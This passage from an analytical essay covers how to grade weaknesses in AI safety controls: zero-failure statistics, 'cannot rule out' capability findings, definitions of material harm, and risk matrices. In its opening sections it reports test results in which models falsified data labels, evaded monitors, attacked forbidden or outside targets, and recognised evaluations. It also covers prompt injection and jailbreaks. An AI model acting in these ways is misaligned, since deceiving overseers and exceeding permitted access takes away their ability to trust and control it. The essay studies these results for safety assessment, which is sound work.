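The true failure rate may be far below the 1% limit, and 300 tests can't show whether it is, so the limit is not an estimate of the rate. The rule also doesn't give a 95% probability that the rate is under 1%, since that would depend in part on what the grader had reason to believe before the tests. A tester would need three million clean trials to bring the limit down to one in a million.

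OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, shows how easily a small test can miss a real failure. Apollo Research, an outside organisation, gave the model a simulated research task on AI welfare, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Had Apollo stopped after 300 runs, it would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no falsification. Apollo found no false labels in another 20,000 runs in which the prompts explained the harm that false data would cause. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the falsification rate for that task with that explanation is 0.015%.

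OpenAI also simulated the model's work on 54,218 of its own past coding tasks and had a monitor flag misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. The monitor raised 34 flags at level 3 and none at level 4, the level for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. The rule gives an upper limit of about one level-4 flag in 18,000 tasks, but this limit doesn't account for plans the monitor failed to notice. In tests described in the same report, the model sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers instructed it to. The absence of level-4 flags therefore constrains F for the model's behaviour only as far as the monitor is reliable.

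The rule causes trouble when graders combine or compare its results. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that multiplying such limits gives a result more pessimistic than the 5% level implies. A grader who used an upper limit for each of the four factors would get a product much higher than a 95% limit on the whole. The paper also warns about comparing figures produced by different methods. If one classifier has no failures in 50 tests and another has three in 100, the first's upper limit of 6% is higher than the second's observed rate of 3%, but that is no reason to prefer the second. Graders can avoid both mistakes by recording a best estimate for each factor and keeping the upper limit separate.

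### Users who search, and models that notice

The 3/n limit holds only under certain conditions, which O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, lists as independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability. AI tests can violate independence without anyone noticing. If a tester writes 30 prompts and rewords each one ten times, the 300 results may contain little more information than 30 would, in which case the limit is nearer 10% than 1%.

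The condition of constant probability does not hold for hostile users, because they search for prompts that work, whereas a test samples from some collection of prompts. Even if an attacker learned nothing from failure, 100 independent attempts against a control that fails 1% of the time would have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 would have a 95% chance. Real attackers do learn, and they share what they find. Once a working jailbreak is public, F may be close to one for people who copy it until the developer blocks it.

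A grader can therefore judge an attacker's chances better from repeated attempts than from single ones. OpenAI reports that its new model withstood 99.79% of queries in an internal test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran 1,810 attacks and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed, compared with 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different attacks, so repetition doesn't explain the whole difference between their results. Still, a reader who saw only the 99.79% figure could easily think the problem was solved.

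Attackers can affect the other factors too. NIST calls it "threat shifting" when adversaries change their plans to get round the safeguards they see. If customers learn that nobody reads alerts at weekends, attackers will wait for Saturday, and more than two sevenths of attacks will produce alerts that go unread. News of a weakness also attracts more attempts, which raises D. The FDA notes in its guidance that cybersecurity controls may become less effective as new attack methods emerge, so an estimate of F needs a date and a description of who was trying to make the control fail.

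Red teams, which are skilled attackers working for the developer, test a control better than a fixed list of prompts does. Their failure to break it is evidence, but 3/n doesn't measure the strength of that evidence, which depends on how their skill, time and access compare with those of real attackers. A week of work by five experts may be a poor guide to what thousands of users will find in a year.

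The probabilities can also change because of the model. A test may fail to predict behaviour in use because the model recognises the test or because the setting is different. OpenAI planted an easier, forbidden target in the infrastructure around a set of very hard hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

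The UK's AI Security Institute got a different result from a related test. It put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Without instructions about internet use, Astra attacked outside targets, such as open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs. With instructions more explicitly against it, Astra did so in 2 of 500. No real systems were at risk, and Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. The institute could not yet determine how much that suspicion influenced the attacks. A grader might set F at 12% based on this test but would set it near zero based on the first one.

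Apollo faced the same difficulty. At the model's highest reasoning setting, 50.6% of samples included some statement that it was being evaluated. Because of this and a testing period of only three days, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. More runs of the same test would shrink 3/n but would not remove this doubt.

Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers can often calculate how reliable a power grid is from the known failure rates of its parts, but AI systems do not divide into such parts and can fail in ways nobody anticipated. They suggest thinking of failure as a surface that changes over time. A grader should probably widen the range for F whenever users are hostile or the model can recognise a test, even if n is large.

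### "Cannot rule out"

Developers sometimes report the state of their evidence without giving a likelihood. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level of its safety policy. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

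The phrase means that evidence is missing, so one person who puts the chance at 3% and another who puts it at 90% can both use it honestly. It also concerns what the model can do, and a grader still has to work out how that ability would change the four factors. The ability would mostly raise H, because a request that gets past a more capable model's safeguards can do more damage.

OpenAI acted as though Astra might well meet the threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would also slow until the right safeguards were in place. By 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet"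 the threshold. This is somewhat stronger than the earlier wording because it asserts that there is evidence in favour.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company concluded that the model met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

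There is a good case for treating "cannot rule out" as grounds for a high grade. If missing evidence lowered the grade, a developer could get a milder one by testing less. Grading too low is also worse than grading too high, because a company can relax unnecessary safeguards but can't undo an attack. Anthropic reasoned this way in 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Its policy required them for any model that had reached a threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below one, and it kept the option of removing them later.

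The objection is that nothing can be ruled out. However many clean tests a developer runs, the 3/n bound never reaches zero, and a critic can always imagine a better attacker or prompt. If the phrase were enough for the top grade, nearly every gap at a frontier developer would get it, and a board couldn't tell which one to worry about. Developers who are frank about uncertainty would also look worse than overconfident ones. Astra's case doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI's first announcement rested on strong test results as well as missing evidence, whereas the phrase alone would also be true of a model that nobody had tested.

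I think the objection defeats the phrase as it stands, but not the idea behind it.

A developer can rule something out to a stated standard, for example by naming the ability it is worried about, the test that would reveal it, and the chance that the test would miss it. Anthropic's "sufficiently far below" works similarly, because a model that fails much easier tasks is very unlikely to manage the hard ones. But the margin shrinks as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added a caveat about how confidently it could rule that out. Anthropic and OpenAI were judging different abilities under different policies, yet a grader could have much the same doubt about both models and find one classed below the threshold and the other treated as possibly above it.

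A grader who reads "cannot rule out" should therefore ask what the developer tested and what result would have settled the question. If the tests were strong and the model came close to the threshold, a high provisional grade is reasonable, with a review date and a named test that could lower it. If nobody ran the tests, the missing evaluation is itself the gap, and its grade depends on the harm the untested ability could cause. OpenAI took 25 days to replace "cannot rule out" with a finding, but where no adequate test exists yet, a provisional grade could stay in place for years.

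## What counts as material harm from AI

An expected count of harms gives a rude reply the same weight as a poisoned water supply. Financial auditors avoid this problem by considering only material misstatements. The definition of a material weakness in AI controls is likewise incomplete without a definition of "material harm".

### How accountants decide what is material

In the United States, the legal test for materiality comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about facts allegedly missing from a document asking shareholders to approve a sale of their company's assets. The Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. It rejected the lower court's test, which asked only whether a reasonable shareholder *might* consider the fact important. One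 reason was that managers afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivial information. Graders who called every conceivable harm material could do the same to an AI developer's board.

Auditors also need a numerical threshold to plan their work, and a common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax profit. Some use 1% of revenue or 0.5% of total assets instead. For a company with revenue of $1 billion and a pre-tax profit of $40 million, the threshold is $2 million based on profit but $10 million based on revenue.

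In 1999 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, warned auditors in Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 not to rely on the 5% rule alone. Auditors may use a percentage as a first step, but an error of 1% can turn a loss into a profit, conceal a missed forecast or an illegal payment, or earn a manager a bonus. Auditors also set a working threshold, called performance materiality, below the official one, so that small errors are less likely to add up to a material one unnoticed.

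Accounting materiality depends on three things. Every error can be measured in money. The law focuses on one kind of user, the investor, whose decisions auditors can reasonably predict. And each company has one set of accounts, so auditors can set the threshold as a percentage of a total. If any of these changes, the threshold changes too. The accounts of US state and local governments are mainly for citizens and legislators, and auditors judge materiality separately for parts of them, such as each major fund. An error too small to matter to the whole government can therefore be material to one fund.

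Deaths, stolen savings and a rigged election have no common unit of harm. The people affected by AI include customers, employees and strangers who have never heard of the developer, and they would not agree about what matters. There is also no obvious total to measure the harm against. If the threshold were a percentage of the developer's revenue, the biggest company could do the most damage before it counted as material.

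### The thresholds in laws and company policies

Most legislators and companies that have tried to define serious harm from AI have used a number of casualties and a sum of money. California did so in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier developers, and New York did so in its RAISE Act, which originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would set a national threshold. The European Union's AI Act instead lists kinds of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a SaferAI study, quotes the definitions that OpenAI and xAI published in 2025.

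| Text | Term | People | Money | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Over $1 billion in property damage or loss | A single incident, involving listed kinds of model behaviour |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Over $1 billion | Closely follows California |
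| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Over $1 billion in property damage or loss | A single incident, involving listed kinds of model behaviour |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | Serious harm to property or the environment, with no figure | Also covers serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights obligations |
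| OpenAI | Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | None in the definition |
| xAI | Risk threshold for misuse | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |

An accident that killed 40 people would be a serious incident in the EU, but it would fall just short of the American thresholds and far short of what OpenAI calls severe. The thresholds differ partly because they have different purposes. The EU definition determines when a company has to report an event, and reporting takes little effort. SB 53's definition determines which risks a developer's published safety framework must address. A threshold for the top grade of severity has heavier consequences than a reporting threshold, so the EU's threshold of a single death would probably be too low for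 that grade.

Dividing the dollar figure in each pair by the casualty figure also gives an implied value per casualty of $20 million in the American laws and the bill, $10 million in xAI's policy and roughly $100 million in OpenAI's. For comparison, the US Department of Transportation has in recent years valued a life at about $13 million when weighing safety rules. The implied values may be unintentional, but they affect grades. Under OpenAI's definition, a gap that could kill 3,000 people qualifies, but one that could lead to a $50 billion loss does not. Both qualify easily under the American definitions.

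Six invented cases can show where each approach to defining material harm works and where it fails:

- **Just under the line:** an attack on a payment system costs $990 million.
- **Small harms to millions:** scammers use a model to take $200 from each of ten million people.
- **Public help:** a model gives a terrorist instructions that any large library holds, and the attack kills 60 people.
- **One cause among several:** a model writes one of the five parts of a program that shuts down a power grid. Human hackers write the rest, and 60 people die.
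- **Slow damage:** over ten years, false articles written by models persuade much of a country that its courts are corrupt.
- **Near miss:** a model escapes from a test, reaches a hospital's network and stops before changing anything.

### A fixed toll

The toll is the easy part of the definition in the FRONTIER Act. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the toll in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

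- it provides help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- it evades the control of its developer or user

The definition uses the word "material" twice, but the bill's list of definitions doesn't include it. The bill's rules for licensing auditors also mention a "material weakness" without defining it. A grader can use the toll from the bill, but must look elsewhere for what makes a harm or a contribution material.

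A $990 million attack falls below the $1 billion threshold, although it is hardly less serious than one costing $1.01 billion. This is a bigger problem for someone classifying past events than for someone grading a gap, because a grader considers a range of possible outcomes. If an attack through the gap would most likely cost $300 million but has a one in ten chance of costing over $1 billion, the grader can assess the likelihood of the larger loss. The threshold still matters, but a small error in estimating the typical loss no longer decides the grade. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, recommends a safety buffer for borderline cases, so that measurement error doesn't put a dangerous system in too low a tier. It recommends wider buffers where measurement is poorer and where the risk is higher. Performance materiality serves a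 similar purpose in accounting.

The scam costs $2 billion in total but fails the test. Each theft is probably a separate incident, and people were running the scam, so the model wasn't acting without oversight. Requiring a single incident makes sense in a law about catastrophes, but in a grading scheme it would leave out one of the most likely ways a faulty misuse monitor could do great damage, since a monitor that misses one scammer may miss thousands.

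The bill excludes the library case because the information was publicly accessible in a "substantially similar form". The exclusion applies only if the source is not a foundation model, meaning a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. Without this sensible restriction, three rival developers whose models all provide the same weapon recipe could each point to the other two models as proof that the recipe was already public. By contrast, Stelling and colleagues report that Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, which seems to permit that excuse. Cases are harder to judge when a model gathers facts from forty public papers, corrects two mistakes and answers follow-up questions, because that help was not available even though every fact was.

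In the power grid case, the grade depends on whether the model "materially" contributed. If the hackers could have written the fifth part themselves in an afternoon, the model made little difference to the 60 deaths. If none of them knew how to write it, the attack depended on the model. The death toll is the same either way, so a grader needs a separate estimate of how much the model added.

A fixed threshold for deaths or property damage works worst for slow harm. Nobody can attribute the loss of trust in the courts to a single incident, and it may never cause 50 deaths or any property damage. The escape was a near miss with no casualties, but the bill's definition concerns risk, so the escape can still be evidence of a risk that meets the threshold. A definition limited to past harm would exclude it, which would conflict with the audit rule that severity does not depend on whether an error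 actually occurred.

### Events that count without injury

A definition can also list kinds of event that count regardless of how much harm they cause. The FRONTIER Act's list of "critical safety incidents" includes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone is injured. California's SB 53 also lists both, but only if they cause death or bodily injury. The escape from the test in the near miss would therefore probably count under the federal bill, but it would not count in California.

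The bill's list also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Investigators can usually establish that a model escaped, or that someone copied its weights, more easily than they can estimate how many people might have died, so a list of events is attractive when nobody has good estimates of harm.

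But events of the same kind can differ greatly in severity. One model might escape a test by reading a file it shouldn't have, and another by copying itself to servers abroad. The bill's list of definitions doesn't include "loss of control", so both might count. A thief might take the weights of the developer's newest model or of an older one no more capable than models anyone can download. If every gap that could permit such an event were a material weakness, almost any fault in containment or security would get the most severe grade.

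The list also largely omits misuse by customers. The scam, the terrorist's instructions and the attack on the payment system involve no escape, theft of weights or deception of the developer. Under the bill they become critical safety incidents only if they meet the test for catastrophic harm, so the problems with a fixed toll apply to them too. The EU definition covers an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, with no exception for public information or for other causes, so the library and power grid cases could both qualify. It also covers breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, even when they affect a single person. A hiring system that illegally rejects applicants because of their race could therefore meet the definition whether it rejects one person or a million. The definition is useful for deciding what to report, but it can't distinguish those two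 cases by severity.

Slow damage escapes this approach as well, since it has no event to list.

Escapes and stolen weights would work better as indicators of a material weakness, which is how financial auditors treat fraud by senior managers. A grader would have to consider the top grade and explain any decision against it, but would not have to treat every escape as a catastrophe.

### Weighing harm against benefit

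The FRONTIER Act also defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. Licensed auditors would assess the largest developers against this standard.

Let B be the model's expected benefit, R the expected catastrophic harm when its controls work, and G the extra expected harm from a gap. Mitigation is acceptable while B > R + G. A grader who adapted this test to individual gaps would call G material if it was large enough to reverse the inequality.

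Suppose a model is expected to produce $10 billion of benefits and $1 billion of catastrophic harm a year. A gap in its monitoring creates a 1% yearly chance of an attack that would cause $200 billion of harm, which adds $2 billion to the expected harm. The benefits still outweigh the risk, so the gap is immaterial, even if an engineer could close it in a week for $1 million. The same gap in a model with $2.5 billion of benefits would be material. A developer could tolerate worse gaps as its products became more valuable. In financial audit, by contrast, a material weakness is still material when profits are high.

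The comparison is also uneven, because benefits of any kind can count but only catastrophic risks count against them. The $990 million attack, the scam and the damage to the courts would not count, but a slow improvement in people's knowledge of the law from the same model could. The test treats public help and shared causes as the definition of catastrophic risk does, with the same exclusions and the same undefined term, "materially contribute". The near miss matters only if it raises someone's estimate of catastrophic risk.

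Comparing total gains with total losses also raises a question of fairness. The people who gain from a model may be its customers and shareholders, while the people who die in an attack may have had nothing to do with the model. Even if the gains are larger, that doesn't show that the people who bear the losses would accept the trade.

Caputo and colleagues want benefits considered somewhere, because withholding a model has downsides that a list of harms leaves out. For example, people may die if a medical breakthrough comes two years late. But they found benefits very hard to weigh against harms, because benefits tend to be diffuse and difficult to predict, and there is no agreed way to compare a rise in national income with deaths in a terrorist attack. They conclude that risk tiers should focus on harm until the measurements improve.

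Another reason to leave benefits out when grading a gap is that its severity is a separate question from whether to release the model, just as it is separate from the order of repairs. A board may reasonably release a valuable model that has a serious gap, provided the report it receives describes the gap as serious.

### A graded rubric

A rubric divides harm into several levels, rather than drawing one line between material and immaterial harm, and describes each level for different kinds of harm. The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, also sorts harms into categories. The most extensive recent attempt to use a rubric for AI is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. It was a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of the others' answers and reasons,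 and can then revise their own. Its three rounds took place between September and November 2025.

The rubric has five levels and covers ten areas of harm, of which these are four:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities | At most a contained breach of basic data |
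| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, undermining of institutions | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover | Data of over 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance |
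| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or lasting authoritarian rule | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

The rubric works better than a single threshold for several of the six cases. Losses of $990 million and $1.01 billion are both severe. The scam's $2 billion is also severe, because the levels don't require a single incident. The table covers slow damage and grades privacy harm by the number of people affected. However, the levels describe only outcomes, so they give no guidance on whether the help was public or how much one cause contributed. A near miss is negligible unless the grader rates what could have happened.

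Comparisons across a row are less convincing. Election interference is rated "minor", the same level as a broken leg, and an authoritarian takeover is at the same level as a $100 million loss. The implied value of a life also changes between levels. At the top of the third level, 99 casualties correspond to $100 million, or about $1 million each. At the top of the fourth, a million deaths correspond to $10 billion, or $10,000 each. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions at one level may not be equivalent, and suggest that lasting authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

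The financial scale also has a gap between severe and catastrophic, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level. The researchers first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but they found in pilot tests that some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They raised the threshold to $100 billion without changing the severe level. Such a gap is tolerable in a study, but two graders facing a $50 billion loss would each have to choose a level and might disagree.

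The experts used the rubric to rate 24 risks from AI over the five years to 2030. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among the five levels. On average, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments carried on as before. The probability was highest for dangerous AI capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). With pragmatic mitigations, the survey's term for cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, both fell to about 12%. Three others also stayed above 10%: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

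In these figures, "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, a $100 billion loss or the top level in any of the other areas, so experts may have had different harms in mind. They rated only risks in their own fields, so as few as 34 people rated a given risk, and specialists in a danger may be unusually worried about it. The researchers present the percentages as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. They also note that forecasting tournaments have produced far lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

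The five most severe risks also had nearly equal mean scores, between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, and one of them was false information that AI systems spread inadvertently. A grader who rated gaps by type of risk would therefore give almost the same severity to a faulty weapons classifier and a chatbot that invents facts. The rubric can describe how bad an outcome would be, but the grader still has to work out which outcomes a particular gap makes possible.

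Saeri and colleagues caution that people may find it easier to picture the thresholds for security harms than for gradual social and economic change, which could bias the ratings. One result fits that concern. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth when experts could name any three risks that worried them most, but twentieth on the severity scale. The researchers suggest that the rubric may not fully capture some of what experts care about, although experts may also have named prominent risks outside their expertise. A bomb reaches its severity level in a day, but graders assessing gradual damage to the courts could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a country had moved from the third level to the fourth.

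### How much risk companies say they will accept

Developers' published safety frameworks give a grader little help in defining unacceptable harm. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, some of which covered risk tolerance, the greatest risk a company is willing to accept. They looked for a tolerance that specified both the severity and probability of harm. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%.

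The companies wrote mostly about the size of the harm. Meta described outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from scams. OpenAI defined severe harm but gave no figure for how likely that harm could be before the company found the risk unacceptable. Google DeepMind referred to "severe harm" without defining it. xAI had a threshold for misuse but none for loss of control. No company documented a process for setting its risk tolerance, and almost none referred to outside guidance.

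Some companies also judged their risk relative to competitors. Google DeepMind revised its framework during the study, and the new version allowed it to justify a deployment by arguing that the model added little risk compared with competitors' models. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards in some circumstances if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, though it would then also press the US government to act. Under a relative standard, a company can stop counting a harm as material because another company has become less careful, even if the harm is just as severe.

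The scores measure only what companies published, and a company may have a precise tolerance that it hasn't made public. The benchmark comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their standards. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field and that scoring required judgement. Even so, a grader would seldom have found a line between acceptable and unacceptable harm in these documents.

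### The case for leaving the term to judgement

Some experts would leave material harm undefined. Accounting practice supports this view, since international standard-setters have declined to set a single percentage for materiality because it depends on the company. A fixed threshold also encourages people to adjust their estimates. If the threshold is $1 billion, a developer under pressure may lower its estimate of damage from the worst plausible attack to $900 million. The next serious harm from AI may also be of a kind that no list anticipates.

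The evidence for precise numbers is weak too. Caputo and colleagues recommend quantitative tiers for risks that have good models. Cyberattacks may be one such risk, because organisations already report many incidents and small attacks will probably come before large ones. The researchers found the margins of error unacceptably wide for other risks, and they regard damage to fundamental rights or to the information environment as inherently qualitative. They suggest describing a set of harmful scenarios for these risks in advance and assigning a lower tier when only part of a scenario occurs. Stelling and colleagues add that flexible frameworks can help companies learn, and that some people believe rigid commitments distort risk assessment.

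Accountants also judge what is material, but within limits that AI graders lack. If an auditor decides that a misstatement is immaterial, the SEC or a court can later examine the decision, using a legal test from 1976 and many decided cases. The auditor's estimate is in dollars, and others can check it against the accounts. An AI developer that calls a harm immaterial is often judging its own product, has no precedents to follow, and saves money by choosing the lower grade. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell whether a company's decisions are consistent with a standard it has never stated. Caputo and colleagues argue that governments and public deliberation should settle how much danger society accepts, and that leaving "material harm" undefined in practice lets the companies decide.

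The reply seems stronger, but it supports a number as a starting point, not as the whole definition. The SEC's staff took much the same position on the 5% rule. For AI, a workable definition could be:

A harm is material if more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or if losses exceed $1 billion. These totals include all the harm that the same gap lets through. A smaller harm is also material if the grader explains in writing why it is worse than the numbers indicate.

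The numbers come from the American laws and the bill. They have no deeper justification, but using the same ones would let readers compare grades from different developers. Adding together all the harm from one gap means the scam counts as material. Acceptable reasons in the second sentence might include permanent damage, the loss of an essential service, or harm to the rights of a great many people. A scheme could list these reasons in advance, as the SEC's staff did for small misstatements. Graders could then use judgement to count a harm below the threshold as material, but not to exclude one above it. Grading slow damage to institutions would still depend almost entirely on the written reason, and careful graders could easily disagree.

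## Risk matrices and their faults

After estimating how likely a harm is and how large it could be, a grader has to combine the two estimates into one grade. Many organisations do this with a risk matrix, a table with categories of likelihood along one side, categories of harm along the other and a risk level in each cell. An influential example is in the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), an engineering standard for hazards in military equipment, better known as MIL-STD-882E. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page on defence purchasing, lists an amended version dated 27 September 2023, but the details below follow the 2012 text.

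### How the military matrix works

The grader first chooses a severity category. A hazard belongs in a category if it could meet any one of the criteria in that row.

| Severity | People | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible, significant damage | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Reversible, significant damage | $1 million to $10 million |
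| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs working days | Reversible, moderate damage | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Minimal damage | Under $100,000 |

The grader then chooses one of six probability levels. The department describes each level both for a single item and for a whole fleet. A Remote hazard, for example, is unlikely to occur in the life of one aircraft, but engineers can reasonably expect it to occur somewhere in the fleet. The department prefers measured rates to these descriptions, and engineers have to document any numbers they use. An appendix suggests the ranges in the first column below, which apply to the life of a single item.

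| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in 1 million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

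Suppose a faulty fuel valve could start a fire that kills an aircraft's crew, and engineers put the chance at one in 5,000 over the aircraft's life. The harm is Catastrophic and the probability is Remote, so the risk is Serious.

The sixth level, Eliminated, is only for hazards that no longer exist. The department does not let engineers claim it based on training, warnings or protective equipment. By the same logic, an AI developer couldn't claim to have eliminated a kind of misuse by forbidding it in the terms of service.

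The risk level determines who must accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it. Under the department's purchasing rules, the senior acquisition official of the military service accepts High risks, the executive responsible for a group of programmes accepts Serious ones, and the programme manager accepts Medium and Low ones. A representative of the equipment's users must also agree to any High or Serious risk.

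Organisations can adapt the matrix with approval, which makes their grades harder to compare. Under the US Air Force's local rules for its Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a group of test facilities, a risk graded Serious under the standard becomes Medium. The commander or director of the responsible group or division can approve that risk. An outsider who saw only the Medium grade would underestimate the hazard.

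### Why software gets a different table

The Department of Defense does not rely on severity and probability alone for software. Most software serves one particular application, so engineers have no historical data from which to estimate how often a given function will fail, and they can't estimate its reliability as they would for hardware. They consider instead how much control the software has over something dangerous, and whether a person or another system could intervene. There are five categories:

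1. Autonomous software acts on its own, and nothing can reliably intervene in time.
2. Semi-autonomous software acts on its own but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or it displays information that an operator must act on at once.
3. Redundant fault-tolerant software needs a person or another system to complete its commands, or supplies information for critical decisions, and has several independent backups.
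4. Influential software supplies information for decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident.
5. The last category has no effect on safety.

A second table combines these categories with severity to determine how thoroughly engineers must check the software. If autonomous software could kill someone, they have to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If influential software could contribute to a death, they can skip the analysis of design and code. The department stresses that this table looks like a risk matrix but does not assess risk.

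When engineers don't do the required work, the department treats the missing evidence as a risk. For software in the most demanding group, the engineers must record its contribution to the system's risk as High. The programme manager then has to decide whether to pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting a High risk.

This approach suits AI because developers also lack a useful failure history for a new model but usually know what it can do without a person's approval. They could require much more testing for an agent that runs commands on a power company's servers than for a model that drafts reports for an engineer to check, without first estimating a failure rate for either. The rule about unfinished work would also stop a developer from getting a milder grade by testing less.

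The categories are a worse fit for evaluations. An evaluation only supplies information, so a grader might call it influential and ask for relatively little checking, even when every safeguard depends on the result. The third category fits no better, because it assumes independent backups, which a developer whose safeguards all depend on one result doesn't have. The required code analysis is also hard to apply to a model, because its behaviour comes mostly from learned weights that nobody can read the way engineers read a program.

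### What a consistent matrix would require

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that little rigorous research had tested whether matrices improve decisions, and examined their mathematics. Suppose every hazard has a true probability and a true consequence, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and its risk is the product of the two. The matrix sorts hazards into cells and colours each cell green for low risk, yellow for medium or red for high. Cox proposed three conditions for the colours to match the underlying risks at least roughly:

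- **Weak consistency:** every hazard in a red cell has a higher risk than every hazard in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** if a hazard's probability and consequence both rise gradually, it cannot go from green to red without passing through another colour.
- **Consistent colouring:** cells with similar risks have the same colour, and a cell is yellow only if it lies between red and green cells or its risks overlap with both.

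Weak consistency means that a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Suppose a green cell is to the left of a red one, and their shared edge is at a consequence of 0.5 and runs from a probability of 0.4 to 0.6. A hazard just on the green side of the edge's upper end has a risk of about 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30, while one just on the red side of its lower end has a risk of about 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20. The green hazard is riskier than the red one, which violates weak consistency.

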